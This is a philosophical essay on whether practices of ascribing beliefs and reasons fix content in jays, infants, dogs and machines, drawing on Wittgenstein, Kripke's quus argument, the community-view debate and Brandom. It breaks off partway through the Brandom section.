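# Whether Social Practices of Ascribing Reasons Can Fix Content in Systems Without Language

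## The question, and why behaviour alone leaves content open

People explain much of what animals and machines do as they explain one another, by citing beliefs, desires and reasons. Philosophers disagree about whether these ascriptions report facts that already held, or whether the practice of making them, with its standards for getting them right, is part of what makes those facts hold. The disagreement is sharpest over systems without language, meaning animals, infants and machines that cannot make claims and answer for them, and so cannot dispute what others ascribe to them.

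One morning, a jay in an aviary pushes a nut into the soil beside a post, and in the afternoon it flies back and digs there. Its keeper says that it went back because it believes there is food by the post. In saying this, she ascribes a belief to the bird. The belief's content, that there is food by the post, determines when the belief is correct and when it is mistaken. It is correct if the nut is still in the soil and mistaken if a mouse took the nut at noon, however confidently the bird digs. Philosophers call these the belief's correctness conditions. Desires and intentions have similar conditions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), going to the theatre on Wednesday accords with an intention to see the play that night, and staying at home to mark exams does not.

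The keeper's word "because" can introduce a cause or a reason. Hunger helped to cause the digging, and so did some change that the morning's work left in the bird's brain. A reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act or a belief, which a change in brain tissue, as such, does not do. The presence of food by the post would be a reason to dig there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* makes a further distinction using Othello, who kills Desdemona because he falsely believes that she has been unfaithful. He had no normative reason, because nothing justified the killing. His motivating reason was her supposed infidelity, and the fact that he believed in it explains the act. The jay that digs after the mouse has taken the food is in a similar position. No food is there to favour the digging, but the keeper can still explain it by what the bird took to be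 so. Her explanation works only if the bird's state has a content.

A reason may also be a cause. Many philosophers denied this until Donald Davidson's 1963 article "Actions, Reasons and Causes", which, according to the chapter *Reasons, actions, and the will*, did most to overturn the consensus. Davidson held that a person's reason consists of a favourable attitude towards acts of some kind and a belief that this act is of that kind, and that the two together cause the act. If he was right, and his account extends to jays, the bird's belief causes the digging. But the belief counts as a reason for digging, rather than for preening or singing, because of its content, and the source of that content is still unexplained.

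### Three things that "fixing" can mean

Someone who holds that our practice of ascribing reasons fixes the content of the jay's belief could mean any of three things.

The boldest view is that ascription constitutes content. The jay's state is about food because competent people do, or properly would, ascribe a belief about food to it, and nothing further in the bird has to make it so. If content requires actual ascribers, a jay in a forest that nobody visits believes nothing. Interpretivism, the view that having a belief consists in being correctly interpretable as having it, avoids that result but needs an account of what makes an interpretation correct. A signpost points to the village only because people use it that way, and philosophers call such content derivative intentionality. Original intentionality is content that does not depend on interpretation from outside the individual or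 community that has it. If outside ascription constitutes the content of the jay's belief, that belief, like the signpost, lacks original intentionality.

A more modest claim is that ascription tracks content that is already there. On this view, the bird's state was about food before the keeper arrived. She discovered this, and she could have got it wrong. Something else fixed the content, perhaps the bird's evolutionary history or its own learning, and her practice of ascribing reasons has no effect on it.

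The remaining possibility is that ascription changes the system by causing it to acquire the content. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* describes a child whose parents point at a table and say "table". They encourage her to try the word, reward her when she says it in front of tables, and correct her when she says it in front of a chair. By treating her noises as attempts at a word, they help her learn to use it. Ascription is a cause of content here, and the content may well remain after the ascription stops.

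To fix content, in the strict sense, is to make a state have one content rather than another. Social practices of ascribing reasons could do this by constituting the content or by changing it. Tracking content is different, because it means finding out which content a state already has. The claims that these practices track, constitute or change content need separate tests, since evidence for one may not bear on the others. For example, evidence that a practice changes what people believe does not show that it constitutes the contents of their beliefs, because a blow to the head can also change what people believe without constituting those contents.

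### The pupil and the quus function

Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains the best-known reason to doubt that we can read a system's content off its behaviour, which would be simpler than appealing to a practice of ascription. A teacher has taught a pupil to write out series of numbers on command, so that at "+2" he writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and has tested him up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to go on past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. Told to look at what he has done, the pupil does not understand and says that he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples does not help, because he agrees with all of them. Wittgenstein suggests that this person naturally takes the order as others would take "Add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000", and compares him to someone who, when another person points, looks from the fingertip back towards the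 wrist.

The teacher will say that the pupil has gone wrong, because the order meant writing 1002 after 1000. But nobody giving such an order thinks of every step, such as writing 1868 after 1866 or 100036 after 100034. The teacher may reply that the order meant the general rule, to write the next number but one each time, and that the steps follow from it. But the teacher and pupil disagree about what follows from those words. Following a rule means being guided by a standard of correctness, not just happening to match it, and the pupil's first five hundred or so answers matched at least two standards.

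Saul Kripke gave the problem its standard form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that a speaker has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. (Everyone has some such limit, and a low one keeps the arithmetic easy.) Somebody asks her for 68 + 57 and she answers 125. A sceptic now proposes that by "+" she has always meant a different function, quus, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes with the sign ⊕:

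x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

For 68 and 57, addition gives 125. To work out the quus of the same pair, check the condition first. Neither 68 nor 57 is less than 57, so the second line applies and the answer is 5. If she meant quus, then "125" was a mistake. Her past answers cannot settle which she meant:

| Query | Answer if "+" means plus | Answer if "+" means quus |
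|---|---|---|
| 12 + 10 (asked before) | 22 | 22 |
| 55 + 55 (asked before) | 110 | 110 |
| 68 + 57 (new) | 125 | 5 |

The two functions agree on every sum she has ever done. A few thousand more would not help, because the sceptic can move the point where the functions diverge beyond the largest of them.

The sceptic accepts that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. He also grants the speaker perfect recall of everything she has done and everything that has passed through her mind, and asks which of those facts made "+" stand for addition. If she cannot find one even then, he concludes that there was none. Kripke calls the quus hypothesis wild and does not expect anyone to believe it, but he argues that if it is false, something must make it false.

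She could answer that she had in mind an instruction to add x and y by counting x marbles into one heap and y into another, pushing the heaps together and counting them all. The sceptic will then ask what she meant by "count", and suggest that she meant "quount", which agrees with counting for every heap she has met so far. The instruction is also a string of signs that people can interpret in more than one way. She can talk, and so could Wittgenstein's pupil, but nothing they said settled what they meant. The jay's inability to tell anyone what it meant therefore can't be the only reason its content is uncertain. If the practice of giving reasons helps fix what speakers mean, it must do more than supply further evidence of the same sort.

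The sceptic's argument does not depend on numbers or words. Paul Boghossian, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observed that it uses only features of content itself and nothing about what sort of thing has it, so it applies to anything that supposedly has content, including the jay. Every item the jay has dug up so far was edible, and was also a small hard object that smelled of nut. Suppose the keeper swaps the latest nut for a wooden bead rubbed with nut oil. The bird flies to the post and digs whether it believes that food is there or that a small nut-scented object is there, although the first belief would be false and the second true.

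### Why dispositions seem not to help

An obvious reply is that content depends on what the system would do, not just on what it has done. A glass that never breaks is still fragile if it would break when dropped. Similarly, perhaps to mean addition by "+" is to be disposed to give the sum when asked, and a jay's belief is about food if the bird would drop the bead and keep the nut. Kripke's sceptic has three objections to this reply.

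First, dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before reading them out, so she has no disposition to answer questions about them. We can therefore define another function, skaddition, which gives the sum when the numbers are small enough for her to have a disposition to add them, and gives 5 otherwise. Everything she would ever say fits both functions. Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions are also unlimited in a sense. A glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it arrived. Boghossian objected that the glass can stay just as it is in the imagined journey, whereas the adder would need something like a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody thinks this gives her the potential to be world champion. The objection seems sound against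 Blackburn's version. It is strongest for mathematical rules, which cover infinitely many cases. A jay's belief about one post does not, though the concept of food in it may.

People also have dispositions to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. Most people would say that she means addition and gets it wrong. But if her dispositions determine what she means, then she means a different function, addition without carrying, and 28 is the right answer. She could then never be mistaken, and a state that cannot be mistaken has no real correctness conditions and therefore no content.

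Jared Warren (2020) tried to account for error by counting only stable dispositions in normal situations, those in which the speaker is clear-headed and not drunk, exhausted or ill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a speaker could meet that description while meaning some quus-like function and answering wrongly by that function's standard, and that only a clause about what she means would exclude this. Warren's defenders could reply that if meaning simply is a stable disposition of this kind, such a speaker is impossible, and that insisting otherwise assumes meaning is something more. But Warren defines normal situations by unimpaired thinking, and the woman who forgets to carry may be unimpaired when she makes her mistake.

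The last objection, which Kripke thought lay behind nearly all the others, is that a disposition concerns what someone will do, while meaning bears on what she ought to do. If she meant addition and intends to keep to what she meant, she should say 125, but she may be tired and say something else. This is the most disputed of the three objections. Åsa Wikforss, Kathrin Glüer and Anandi Hattiangadi, among others, deny that meaning prescribes anything. Almost everyone accepts the weaker claim that words can be used correctly or incorrectly, and that is enough to raise the problem. A norm here is just a standard by which a performance counts as correct or incorrect, and it is hard to see how a list of what a creature would do could contain one.

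David Lewis argued in 1983 that the world helps to settle what a speaker means, because a less gerrymandered function is more eligible to be meant. Adding is a way of going on the same, while quadding is worse "by a disjunction", since it does one thing up to a point and another after it. One objection is that a speaker usually knows what she means without first comparing hypotheses for simplicity, and Lewis seems to make that knowledge mysterious. The objection has little force for a jay, which makes no claims about what it means, so his proposal may work better for animals than for people. It would rule out a belief that the thing by the post is food until next March and gravel afterwards. It is less help in choosing between "food" and "small nut-scented object", since neither is obviously gerrymandered.

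Some philosophers think the demand is misconceived. Ginsborg (2020), in *Wittgenstein on Going On*, sets out the main division. Kripke and Crispin Wright read the story of the pupil as a challenge to the ordinary idea of following a rule. John McDowell and Barry Stroud read it as showing that it is a mistake to suppose that someone outside a practice must be able to work out its rules from bare behaviour. McDowell holds that people who can count in twos know what comes after 1000, and that they know it as participants in the practice. He may well be right about counting, but his view is less help to the jay's keeper, who has no practice of the jay's to join and can only watch from outside.

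Ginsborg thinks both camps start at too late a stage, because the pupil is still learning and so cannot be applying a rule he already grasps. She thinks the story concerns something more basic, which she calls going on. This means consciously conforming to what one did before, as when a child continues a pattern of dots or a baby joins in a clapping routine. Writing 1004 fails to fit what came earlier, and on her view no rule is needed to explain this failure. If she is right, a kind of correctness exists before language does. However, she treats the fit as primitive, so she has no further answer for a sceptic who asks why 1002 fits and 1004 does not. Her requirement that conformity be conscious also excludes at least the simplest machines.

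Kripke, on Wittgenstein's behalf, responds by appealing to the community of speakers. Whether that helps with systems outside the community depends partly on what kind of system they are.

### The systems in question

A thermostat is the simplest case. In an old one, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a circuit that starts the boiler, and people say the thermostat thinks the room is too cold. The standard it can fail to meet is a temperature somebody chose, so any content it may have looks derivative. No one built the jay for a purpose, by contrast. It has its own needs, it learns, and it goes hungry if it is wrong about where the food is, but it cannot correct its keeper's account of it. A human infant cannot yet do so either, but the adults who talk to her as if she meant something are bringing her into the practice, so infancy is the natural place to look for ascription that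 changes a system.

Neural networks that handle no language, such as one that sorts photographs of birds, have features of all three. People build them for a purpose, as they do thermostats. They change under correction, as infants do, though the correction is a numerical score and requires no speech. The correction covers a finite set of photographs, which raises the same question as the pupil after 1000, namely what the network's category "jay" includes beyond that set, but here the system offers no account of itself.

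Language models are the disputed case. They produce sentences, offer reasons when asked, and withdraw statements when someone points out an error, so they appear to do what systems without language cannot. But making a claim also involves answering for it, which means standing by it later and losing standing if it proves false. This behaviour doesn't show whether a model does that or only produces the words that people produce when they do it. The dispute also concerns both what the model's sentences mean and whether the model has beliefs with those contents, and these questions are easy to confuse. The way English speakers use the words might settle what the sentences mean, but a sentence can have a meaning without its bearer having a belief, as when a printed notice reading "Wet paint" means that the paint is wet.

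## Wittgenstein and Kripke on communal practice, animals and machines

Kripke's sceptic can reinterpret anything a speaker offers as proof that she meant addition. Wittgenstein traced the problem to the assumption that people have to interpret a rule before they can follow it. An interpretation, he writes in the *Philosophical Investigations*, hangs in the air along with whatever it interprets (§198). If every use of a rule needed an interpretation, an ingenious person could make any action either fit the rule or break it, so there would be no such thing as fitting or breaking it. But people do follow and break rules, and others can usually tell which they are doing. He concludes in §201 that "there is a way of grasping a rule which is *not* an *interpretation*", and that it shows in what people do from one case to the next.

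Wittgenstein gives the example of a walker who reaches a fork, sees a signpost and turns left. The connection between the post and the turn may just be that the walker has learned to react to such signs in this way. An imagined critic objects that this explains how the walker came to turn left, but not what going by a signpost consists in. Wittgenstein replies that he has also indicated that a person goes by a signpost only where there is a regular use of signposts, a custom. In a country without that custom, a traveller who turned left at an arrow-shaped branch would not be going by it, however similar the events in his brain were to the walker's. Wittgenstein adds that there could not have been just one occasion in history on which somebody obeyed a rule or gave an order (§199). He also holds that nobody can obey a rule "privately", because thinking that one is obeying a rule is not the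 same as obeying it (§202).

A competent adder can give reasons for going on as she does, but eventually they run out and she simply acts (§211). Wittgenstein compares this to digging until the spade hits bedrock and turns (§217). So a person's grasp of a rule can't consist entirely in the reasons she could give for her steps. Speakers are a little closer to the jay in this respect, because when their reasons run out they fall back on trained and natural reactions, which the jay also has even though it can never give reasons.

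The custom also depends on agreement. Mathematicians do not come to blows over whether someone has followed a rule (§240). Wittgenstein considers the suggestion that human agreement therefore decides what is true. He replies that people agree in the language they use, and that this is agreement in "form of life" and not in opinions (§241). He compares it to measuring (§242). If people with rulers got a different length for the same table every time they tried, nothing they did would count as measuring it. On this picture, agreement has to be in place before there can be a standard, but it does not decide how long the table is, and a person who says that the table is two metres long isn't talking about what other people would say.

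Readers disagree about how much of a theory this is. Lane argues in *Resolution in §201 of the Philosophical Investigations* that the section undermines itself and that nobody should extract a definite view of rule-following from it. Kripke did extract one. Harald Johannessen writes in *The Paradox in PU § 201* that most Wittgenstein scholars attacked him for it "with an odd fervour", complaining that he had forgotten the second half of the section. Whether or not Kripke's theory is also Wittgenstein's, it is the most explicit attempt to appeal to a community's practice where the sceptic could find no fact about which rule someone is following.

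### Kripke's sceptical solution

A straight solution to the sceptic's problem would find the fact that makes it true that a speaker means plus and not quus. Kripke offers what he calls a sceptical solution, which concedes that there is no such fact and tries to show that people can do without it. He takes the idea from David Hume, who looked for the necessity that connects a cause with its effect and could not find it in any single pair of events. Hume concluded that people call one event the cause of another because events like the second regularly follow events like the first. On this view, the word "cause" does not apply to a pair of events considered alone. Kripke's Wittgenstein holds much the same about the word "means" and a speaker considered alone.

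He begins by asking when people may assert the sentence "Jones means addition by 'plus'", and how having a practice of asserting it under those conditions is useful to them, rather than what would have to be the case for the sentence to be true.

Suppose first that we consider Jones alone. He hears "68 + 57" and confidently says "125". We can say only that he gave the answer that seemed right to him. The same is true of a man who confidently says "5", and nothing in this description makes either of them wrong. In a similar case from Wittgenstein, a man writes "S" in his diary whenever he has a certain sensation (§258). He has no way to check whether today's sensation is the right one, so whatever seems right to him is right, and calling it "right" adds nothing.

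After listening to Jones's answers, Smith may say that Jones means addition if, in enough cases and especially in simple ones, they match the answers Smith himself is inclined to give. Jones can make mistakes, provided Smith can see him going about the sum in the usual way. Kripke says, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that answering 5 to 68 + 57 is too bizarre to count as that sort of mistake. Jones may also say, without consulting anyone, that he means addition, but others can correct both him and Smith.

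Kripke's account handles the case of the woman who forgets to carry when adding better than the theory that meaning is a disposition does. It lets her neighbours say that she means addition and has got the sum wrong, because they recognise her procedure as their own done badly.

Most of the correcting happens in childhood. Adults tell a child when she has not yet learned to add, and once she has passed enough of their tests, they treat her as someone who can. They then rely on her answers to new sums, which is the purpose of the practice. A customer who buys 68 apples and 57 pears wants the grocer to count 125 pieces of fruit, and calling the grocer an adder is a way of saying that he can be trusted to do this. If someone kept giving quus-like answers despite correction, others would stop dealing with him in matters that involve addition.

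Kripke also holds that if Jones does not answer "125", and keeps on like that, others may no longer say that he means addition. This reverses the usual reading of "if Jones means addition, he will answer '125'", which makes his meaning sound like the cause of his answer. Kripke does not think a shared grasp of the same concept explains why people agree about sums. He treats their agreement as a brute fact on which talk of shared concepts depends. The same goes for other words. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we may say that someone means green by "green" when we have observed, often enough, that she uses the word as we do.

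Kripke agrees with the sceptic that there is no fact of the kind the sceptic wanted about what someone means, so it isn't quite right to describe his view as the view that ascription constitutes content. He allows people to say that it is true that Jones means addition, but he thinks that calling the ascription true adds nothing to the ascription itself.

Boghossian and others object that Kripke's solution relies on facts about which rule a person follows, although it denies that there are any. Under the solution, Smith may say that Jones means addition by "plus" only when their answers agree, and this is a norm that Smith can follow or violate. But if no fact settles which rule Jones follows for "plus", no fact settles which rule Smith follows for "means addition". His rule might require agreement until next March and disagreement after that.

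Saying that ascriptions of meaning were never meant to state facts doesn't help the sceptical solution, because sentences that state no facts still have conditions for correct use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man called Glenn who says "Let's write a fugue!" We would suppose that he uses the sentence correctly if he plans to write a fugue. A sceptic can suggest that this holds only up to some date, and that afterwards he uses it correctly if he plans to write a novel. Something about Glenn or his community has to rule this out, but the sceptical solution began by agreeing that nothing does.

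George Wilson tried to save the solution by reading it less drastically. On his reading, the sceptic has refuted only the idea that a speaker picks out some property in advance and ties her word to it, so that the property settles every later use. Wilson holds that there are still facts about what people mean, but that their use of a word settles these facts gradually. Alexander Miller has objected that the sceptic's challenge can be raised against these facts too. Miller may be right, but a defender of communal practice probably needs something like Wilson's version, because in it the practice helps determine what a word means.

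### Crusoe and the dog

Kripke says his account allows that Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, could follow rules. But if we think of Crusoe as following rules, we are taking him into our community and applying our criteria to him. The account rules out meaning for a person *considered* in isolation, and people can judge a castaway by the same tests they apply to their neighbours. So Crusoe doesn't have to take part in the community's life, or even know that anyone is thinking about him.

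If that is all it takes, nothing in the wording seems to exclude a dog. No dog passes our tests for meaning addition, but some of our tests for belief require no speech. A woman who believes that her husband is at the door gets up, listens, goes to open it, and looks surprised if she finds the postman. A dog can do most of this. Wittgenstein is willing to say that a dog believes his master is at the door (Part II, i). He asks whether the dog can also believe that his master will come the day after tomorrow. Instead of answering directly, he asks what the dog fails to do here, and how he himself does it. Similarly, we say that a dog is afraid his master will beat him, but not that he is afraid his master will beat him tomorrow (§650).

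The difference seems to lie in what would count as evidence. A dog that fears an immediate beating cowers and keeps away from the stick. It is hard to think of anything the dog could do today that would count as fear of tomorrow's beating in particular, whereas a person can say "tomorrow" or cross the days off a calendar. Wittgenstein sets a similar limit on pretending. Someone might teach a dog to howl as if in pain when nothing hurts, but the surroundings that would make the howling a pretence are missing (§250). He also says that only those who have mastered a language can hope, and compares hope to a concept describing handwriting, which does not apply to creatures that do not write.

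Taking the dog into our community on the same terms as Crusoe therefore gives it some beliefs but not others. Which ones it gets depends on how much of our pattern of behaviour it shares, which is a sensible result. But if a ship reached the island, Crusoe could answer the crew's questions and tell them that they had misunderstood him, and the dog could not. Our community can apply its criteria to the dog, but it can't correct the dog and hear its reply, as it does with Jones.

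Kripke notices a problem about entitlement even in Crusoe's case. He says in a note that if Wittgenstein had a difficulty here, it might be over our *right* to take Crusoe into our community and attribute our rules to him, and he cites §200. There Wittgenstein imagines two members of a tribe that has no games, who sit at a chessboard and go through all the moves of a game. Anyone who saw them would say they were playing chess. He then imagines two people yelling and stamping in a way that can be translated, under a scheme somebody has worked out, into a proper game of chess, and he asks what right anyone would have to call that a game. A clever enough scheme could translate even the sound of rain on a tin roof into a game of chess. So there has to be some limit on whom or what a community may take in, and agreement under *some* translation can't be that limit, because it is too easy to find.

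Wittgenstein suggests a better one in *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, a posthumous selection from his notebooks. One chimpanzee scratches a simple figure in the earth, and a second then scratches a row of the same figures (Part VI, §42). Wittgenstein says that the first has not given a rule and the second is not following one, whatever went on in their minds. But suppose observers saw a kind of instruction, in which one animal showed the other how to do it, the other imitated it, some attempts succeeded and others failed, and there was reward and punishment. Suppose the trained chimpanzee then made rows out of figures it had never seen before. In that case, he says, we would probably say that one chimpanzee was writing down rules and the other was following them.

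These chimpanzees have no language and give no reasons, and human beings neither teach nor correct them. It is apt to speak of a rule because the chimpanzees correct each other. In Crusoe's case, by contrast, we apply all the tests. If Wittgenstein is right, having a standard of one's own may require a practice of correction but not speech. The example is imaginary, though, and "we should probably say" is about when people would use the word "rule". It would not answer a sceptic who asked which rule the chimpanzees were following, since their training would cover only a finite number of figures.

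### Machines

A defender of facts about meaning might answer the sceptic by having the speaker build a machine that adds and say that by "+" she means whatever function the machine computes. Kripke rejects this answer. If "the machine" refers to its written program, the sceptic can reinterpret the program's symbolic instructions as he reinterpreted "count". If it refers to the physical object, there are two further difficulties.

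The physical machine is finite and accepts only so many digits, while addition covers every pair of numbers. Its wires can also melt and its gears can slip, so its actual outputs may not be the ones it ought to give. To find out what function it computes, we would have to set aside the malfunctions, but we can't identify them without knowing what the designer intended. Kripke points out that a designer could have planned for the wires to melt, so a machine that is malfunctioning by one person's standards could be working perfectly by another's.

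A mechanical adder with eight number wheels shows both difficulties. Add 1 to 99,999,999 and the wheels turn over to 00,000,000. One engineer will say the machine adds and has run out of room. Another could say it was built to give the remainder after dividing the sum by 100,000,000, in which case the answer is right. If a worn gear stops the machine from carrying, it will give 28 for 19 + 19. An engineer can see the wear without asking what anyone intended, but it is a fault only relative to what the gear was for.

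Wittgenstein had made a similar point in the early 1930s, which Raleigh describes in *Wittgenstein's Remarks on Technology and Mental Mechanisms*. A pianola plays music from a roll of punched paper. The meaning of the holes can't just be their effect on the keys, because a pianola in poor condition will produce hisses and bangs from the same roll. If we say that the meaning is the effect on a pianola in good condition, we have assumed that there is a correct way to respond to the holes, which is what we wanted to explain. Raleigh takes this to apply to mental mechanisms as well. A full account of what happens in a person's head when she answers a question would not separate her correct answers from her mistakes unless we already knew what the answers meant. In the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein adds that we are inclined to overlook this because we use a machine, or a drawing of one, as a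 symbol for a certain movement (§193). When we do, we ignore the possibility that its parts will bend or melt, which we would have to consider if we were predicting what a real machine will do.

Kripke's argument is effective against the idea that the mechanism alone determines the function. It is less clear that only a designer's intention could supply what else is needed, since a heart can malfunction even though no one designed it. But for an ordinary computer, the designer's intention is the obvious candidate, and if it determines the function, any content in the computer's states is derivative.

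Wittgenstein also imagines a calculating machine that has come into existence by accident. Someone presses its keys by chance, or an animal walks over them, and it produces the product of 25 and 20 (*Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Part V, §2). On whether the machine calculates, he responds that the signs of mathematics must also have a use "in mufti" (in civilian dress), that is, outside mathematics. People who multiply 25 by 20, for example, go on to order 500 tiles and find that they cover the floor. The accidental machine is not part of any such practice, so the numeral it displays is not yet the answer to anything.

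To take a computer into our community as Kripke takes in Crusoe, we would need more from it than agreement in answers, which a pocket calculator achieves more easily than Jones. We also rely on Jones to use his sums to share out apples and pay bills, and to go back over his working when we tell him he has made a mistake. When a calculator goes wrong, we mend it or throw it away. People can adopt the accidental machine and begin doing their accounts on it, and from then on "500" on its display will mean five hundred. It will mean this because of what people do with it, just as a signpost means the way to the village because of how people use it.

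### Whether one creature could have a custom

The jay's keeper is particularly interested in whether a custom needs more than one participant, because a bird that stores and recovers food by itself has no partner to correct it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* uses "community view" for the claim that language must actually be social, not merely something that others could share. Kripke holds this view. The entry traces the dispute over it to 1954, when A. J. Ayer argued that a Crusoe alone since infancy could invent names for the plants and animals around him, and Rush Rhees, one of Wittgenstein's literary executors, denied it.

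Norman Malcolm, a former student of Wittgenstein's, became the best-known defender of the community view. He held that a rule exists only where a group of people agree in how they act on it. He could cite §§240–242 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, on agreement, and §199, which says that obeying a rule, giving an order and playing chess are customs and institutions, since an institution normally has more than one member. In *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Wittgenstein also asks whether there could be only one person who followed a rule, and whether this is like asking if one man alone could engage in commerce (Part VI, §45). Malcolm pointed out that Defoe's Crusoe grew up in England and took his English to the island.

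Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, who wrote a long commentary on the *Investigations*, replied that a practice has to be regular but need not be shared. A close reading of §199 supports them. Wittgenstein asks there whether only one man could obey a rule, and do so only once in his life. He answers that there could not have been only one *occasion*, but he does not rule out there having been only one man. In §243 he describes people who speak only in monologue, giving themselves orders and blaming themselves, and he thinks an explorer might manage to translate what they say. For Baker and Hacker, a solitary person follows a rule if what he does is complex enough, for instance if he consults a pattern, checks his work against it and corrects what does not match. Other people must be able to learn the rule, even if none of them ever has.

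Some of Wittgenstein's other examples suggest that living among others is not enough for someone to be speaking a language or calculating. He imagines people whose work falls into confusion if someone gags them, but whose sounds have no regular connection with what they do, and he declines to call these sounds a language (§207). He also imagines that a god creates, for two minutes, an exact copy of part of England, in which one man is doing just what an English mathematician does when he calculates (*Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Part VI, §34). Although this man has neighbours, Wittgenstein doubts that we should say he is calculating, because we can imagine a past and a future for those two minutes that would make us call what he does something else.

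Baker and Hacker seem to have the better reading of the *Investigations*, though Malcolm has good supporting passages in the later notebooks. The philosophical question does not depend on who reads Wittgenstein better. Azzouni (2010), in *The Rule-Following Paradox and the Impossibility of Private Rule-Following*, writes that many have taken the question to threaten the ordinary picture of mathematics as something a lone individual could do quite independently of a community. Baker and Hacker's requirement of regularity also leaves a worry about solitary practice. In *Man as the Measure*, a review of Kripke's book, Pears asks whether Crusoe's use of his words might have changed during his years alone without his noticing. If he checks today's use against a pattern, his way of reading the pattern may have changed too. A companion might notice the change, unless the companion's use had changed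 in the same way.

On Malcolm's view, the chimpanzees that teach each other may follow a rule, but the solitary jay cannot. On Baker and Hacker's view, the jay could in principle follow one, but it would have to treat something as a standard and correct itself by it, which is more than going back to where the food is.

### Whether a community does better than one person

Kripke argued that one person's dispositions are finite and include dispositions to make mistakes. The same is true of everyone's combined dispositions, so the sceptic need only make skaddition differ from addition in sums that nobody could do. Boghossian added that communities make systematic errors. If bad light leads one person to take a horse for a cow, it will lead most others to do so too, because their eyes are much like hers. A theory on which "cow" applies to whatever the community would call a cow implies that in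 bad light some horses are cows.

Simon Blackburn argued that the members of a community are related to one another much as a single person is to herself at successive moments. If her answer on Tuesday can't show that her answer on Monday was right, it is unclear why her neighbour's answer should. John McDowell similarly objected that if one individual's regular behaviour, described without mentioning norms, does not amount to meaning, it is unclear why matching behaviour by several individuals would. A person who differs from the others is out of step with them, but we need more than that to call her wrong.

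Crispin Wright had defended a communal view and accepted much of this. Wright (1984) restates two conclusions from his earlier book. The first is that members of a community can recover a "thinner" notion of correct and incorrect use. The second is that a community can no more establish objective meaning, which would settle in advance which uses are correct regardless of what anyone later judges, than can someone trying to speak a private language. An individual can be wrong by the community's standard, but there is no further standard by which the whole community can be wrong.

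That is hard to accept for arithmetic, and even harder for jays. If everyone who watches birds came to think that jays bury nuts to please the gods, they would surely be mistaken.

Kripke had anticipated the objection and denied that it applies to him. He says that his Wittgenstein only describes when people may assert that someone means addition, and does not define the right answer to a sum as the answer nearly everyone would give. That definition would be a dispositional theory, for groups, of what makes it true that people mean addition, and he agrees that it would fail for some of the same reasons as the dispositional theory for individuals. When Smith checks Jones's answer, he does the sum himself and gets 125, rather than working out what the majority would say.

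Martin Kusch defends this reply in *A Sceptical Guide to Meaning and Rules* (2006). He argues that critics who find communal dispositions in Kripke's account confuse the conditions for asserting a sentence with facts that would make it true. The account allows people within the practice to say "everyone used to think so, and everyone was wrong." The reply seems to meet the charge as Boghossian and Blackburn state it. It does so by giving up any claim that agreement determines what people mean, so the earlier difficulty about the rule Smith is following remains.

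It also limits what the practice can settle about a creature outside it. If agreement among keepers settles only when one of them may say "the jay believes there is food by the post", it settles something about the keepers rather than the jay. They can correct a colleague who says this of a bird that digs at random, and she can accept the correction or argue. When the jay digs up the scented bead, they will probably say that it was mistaken, because they think of jays as looking for food. People who had a word for small nut-scented objects, and no interest in what birds eat, might say that it had found what it was looking for, even though the jay would behave the same way whichever group was watching.

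## How speakers give one another's claims content

Kripke describes when people may say what a speaker means, but he does not claim that their saying so makes her mean it. The philosopher Robert Brandom comes close to claiming this. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he argues that claims have content because speakers hold one another to them, and he describes the practice in enough detail for a reader to try it on a conversation. *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice* (Brandom 2015), which summarizes the book, identifies a claim's content with its role in reasoning, which consists of what it is a reason for, what is a reason for it and what it rules out. Brandom takes the idea from Gottlob Frege, who held that a sentence saying that the Greeks beat the Persians at Plataea keeps the same conceptual content when someone puts it into the passive, because the same conclusions follow from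 both versions.

Brandom thinks people give claims these roles by treating some moves in conversation as correct and others as incorrect. He therefore needs to explain what it is for a move to be correct without assuming that the move already has content.

### Neither stated rules nor regularities

On one account, which Brandom calls regulism, a performance is correct when it agrees with an explicit rule. Suppose the rule for "bear" is to apply it to large, heavy, furry animals with short tails. A speaker can misapply this rule by counting a sheepdog as heavy. If she needs another rule for applying "heavy", she can misapply that one too, and so on without end. This is Wittgenstein's point about interpretations, and Brandom concludes from it that people must be able to follow some norms that are implicit in what they do and that they have never put into words.

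Brandom rejects regularism, the view that these implicit norms are regularities in behaviour, because of the problem that Kripke's sceptic raised, which Brandom calls gerrymandering. Whatever a speaker does next will fit some regularity that also covers what she did before, so if regularism were true, nobody could ever make a mistake.

### From sanctions to commitments

Brandom's account starts with a performance and the way others respond to it. They can treat it as wrong without having a word for "wrong". In one of his examples, people may enter a certain hut only if they are carrying the right kind of leaf, and the others beat anyone who enters without one. Lauer (2009), in *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism*, explains how Brandom can describe such a sanction without mentioning norms, as a response that makes the performance less likely to happen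 again in those circumstances. But such a description would not distinguish people who follow norms from hens that maintain a pecking order.

The important sanctions are those that change the offender's standing within the practice. Instead of beating an intruder, the others may bar him from the next festival and treat it as a second offence if he turns up anyway. Lauer compares this to a game in which the penalty for a move may simply be a change in the moves open to the player afterwards. Brandom says that people in a conversation have two kinds of standing. Commitments are what a speaker has become answerable for by making a claim, and entitlements are what she is allowed to claim. She undertakes a commitment by doing something that licenses others to attribute it to her. Brandom uses the term "scorekeeping" for keeping track of these commitments and entitlements.

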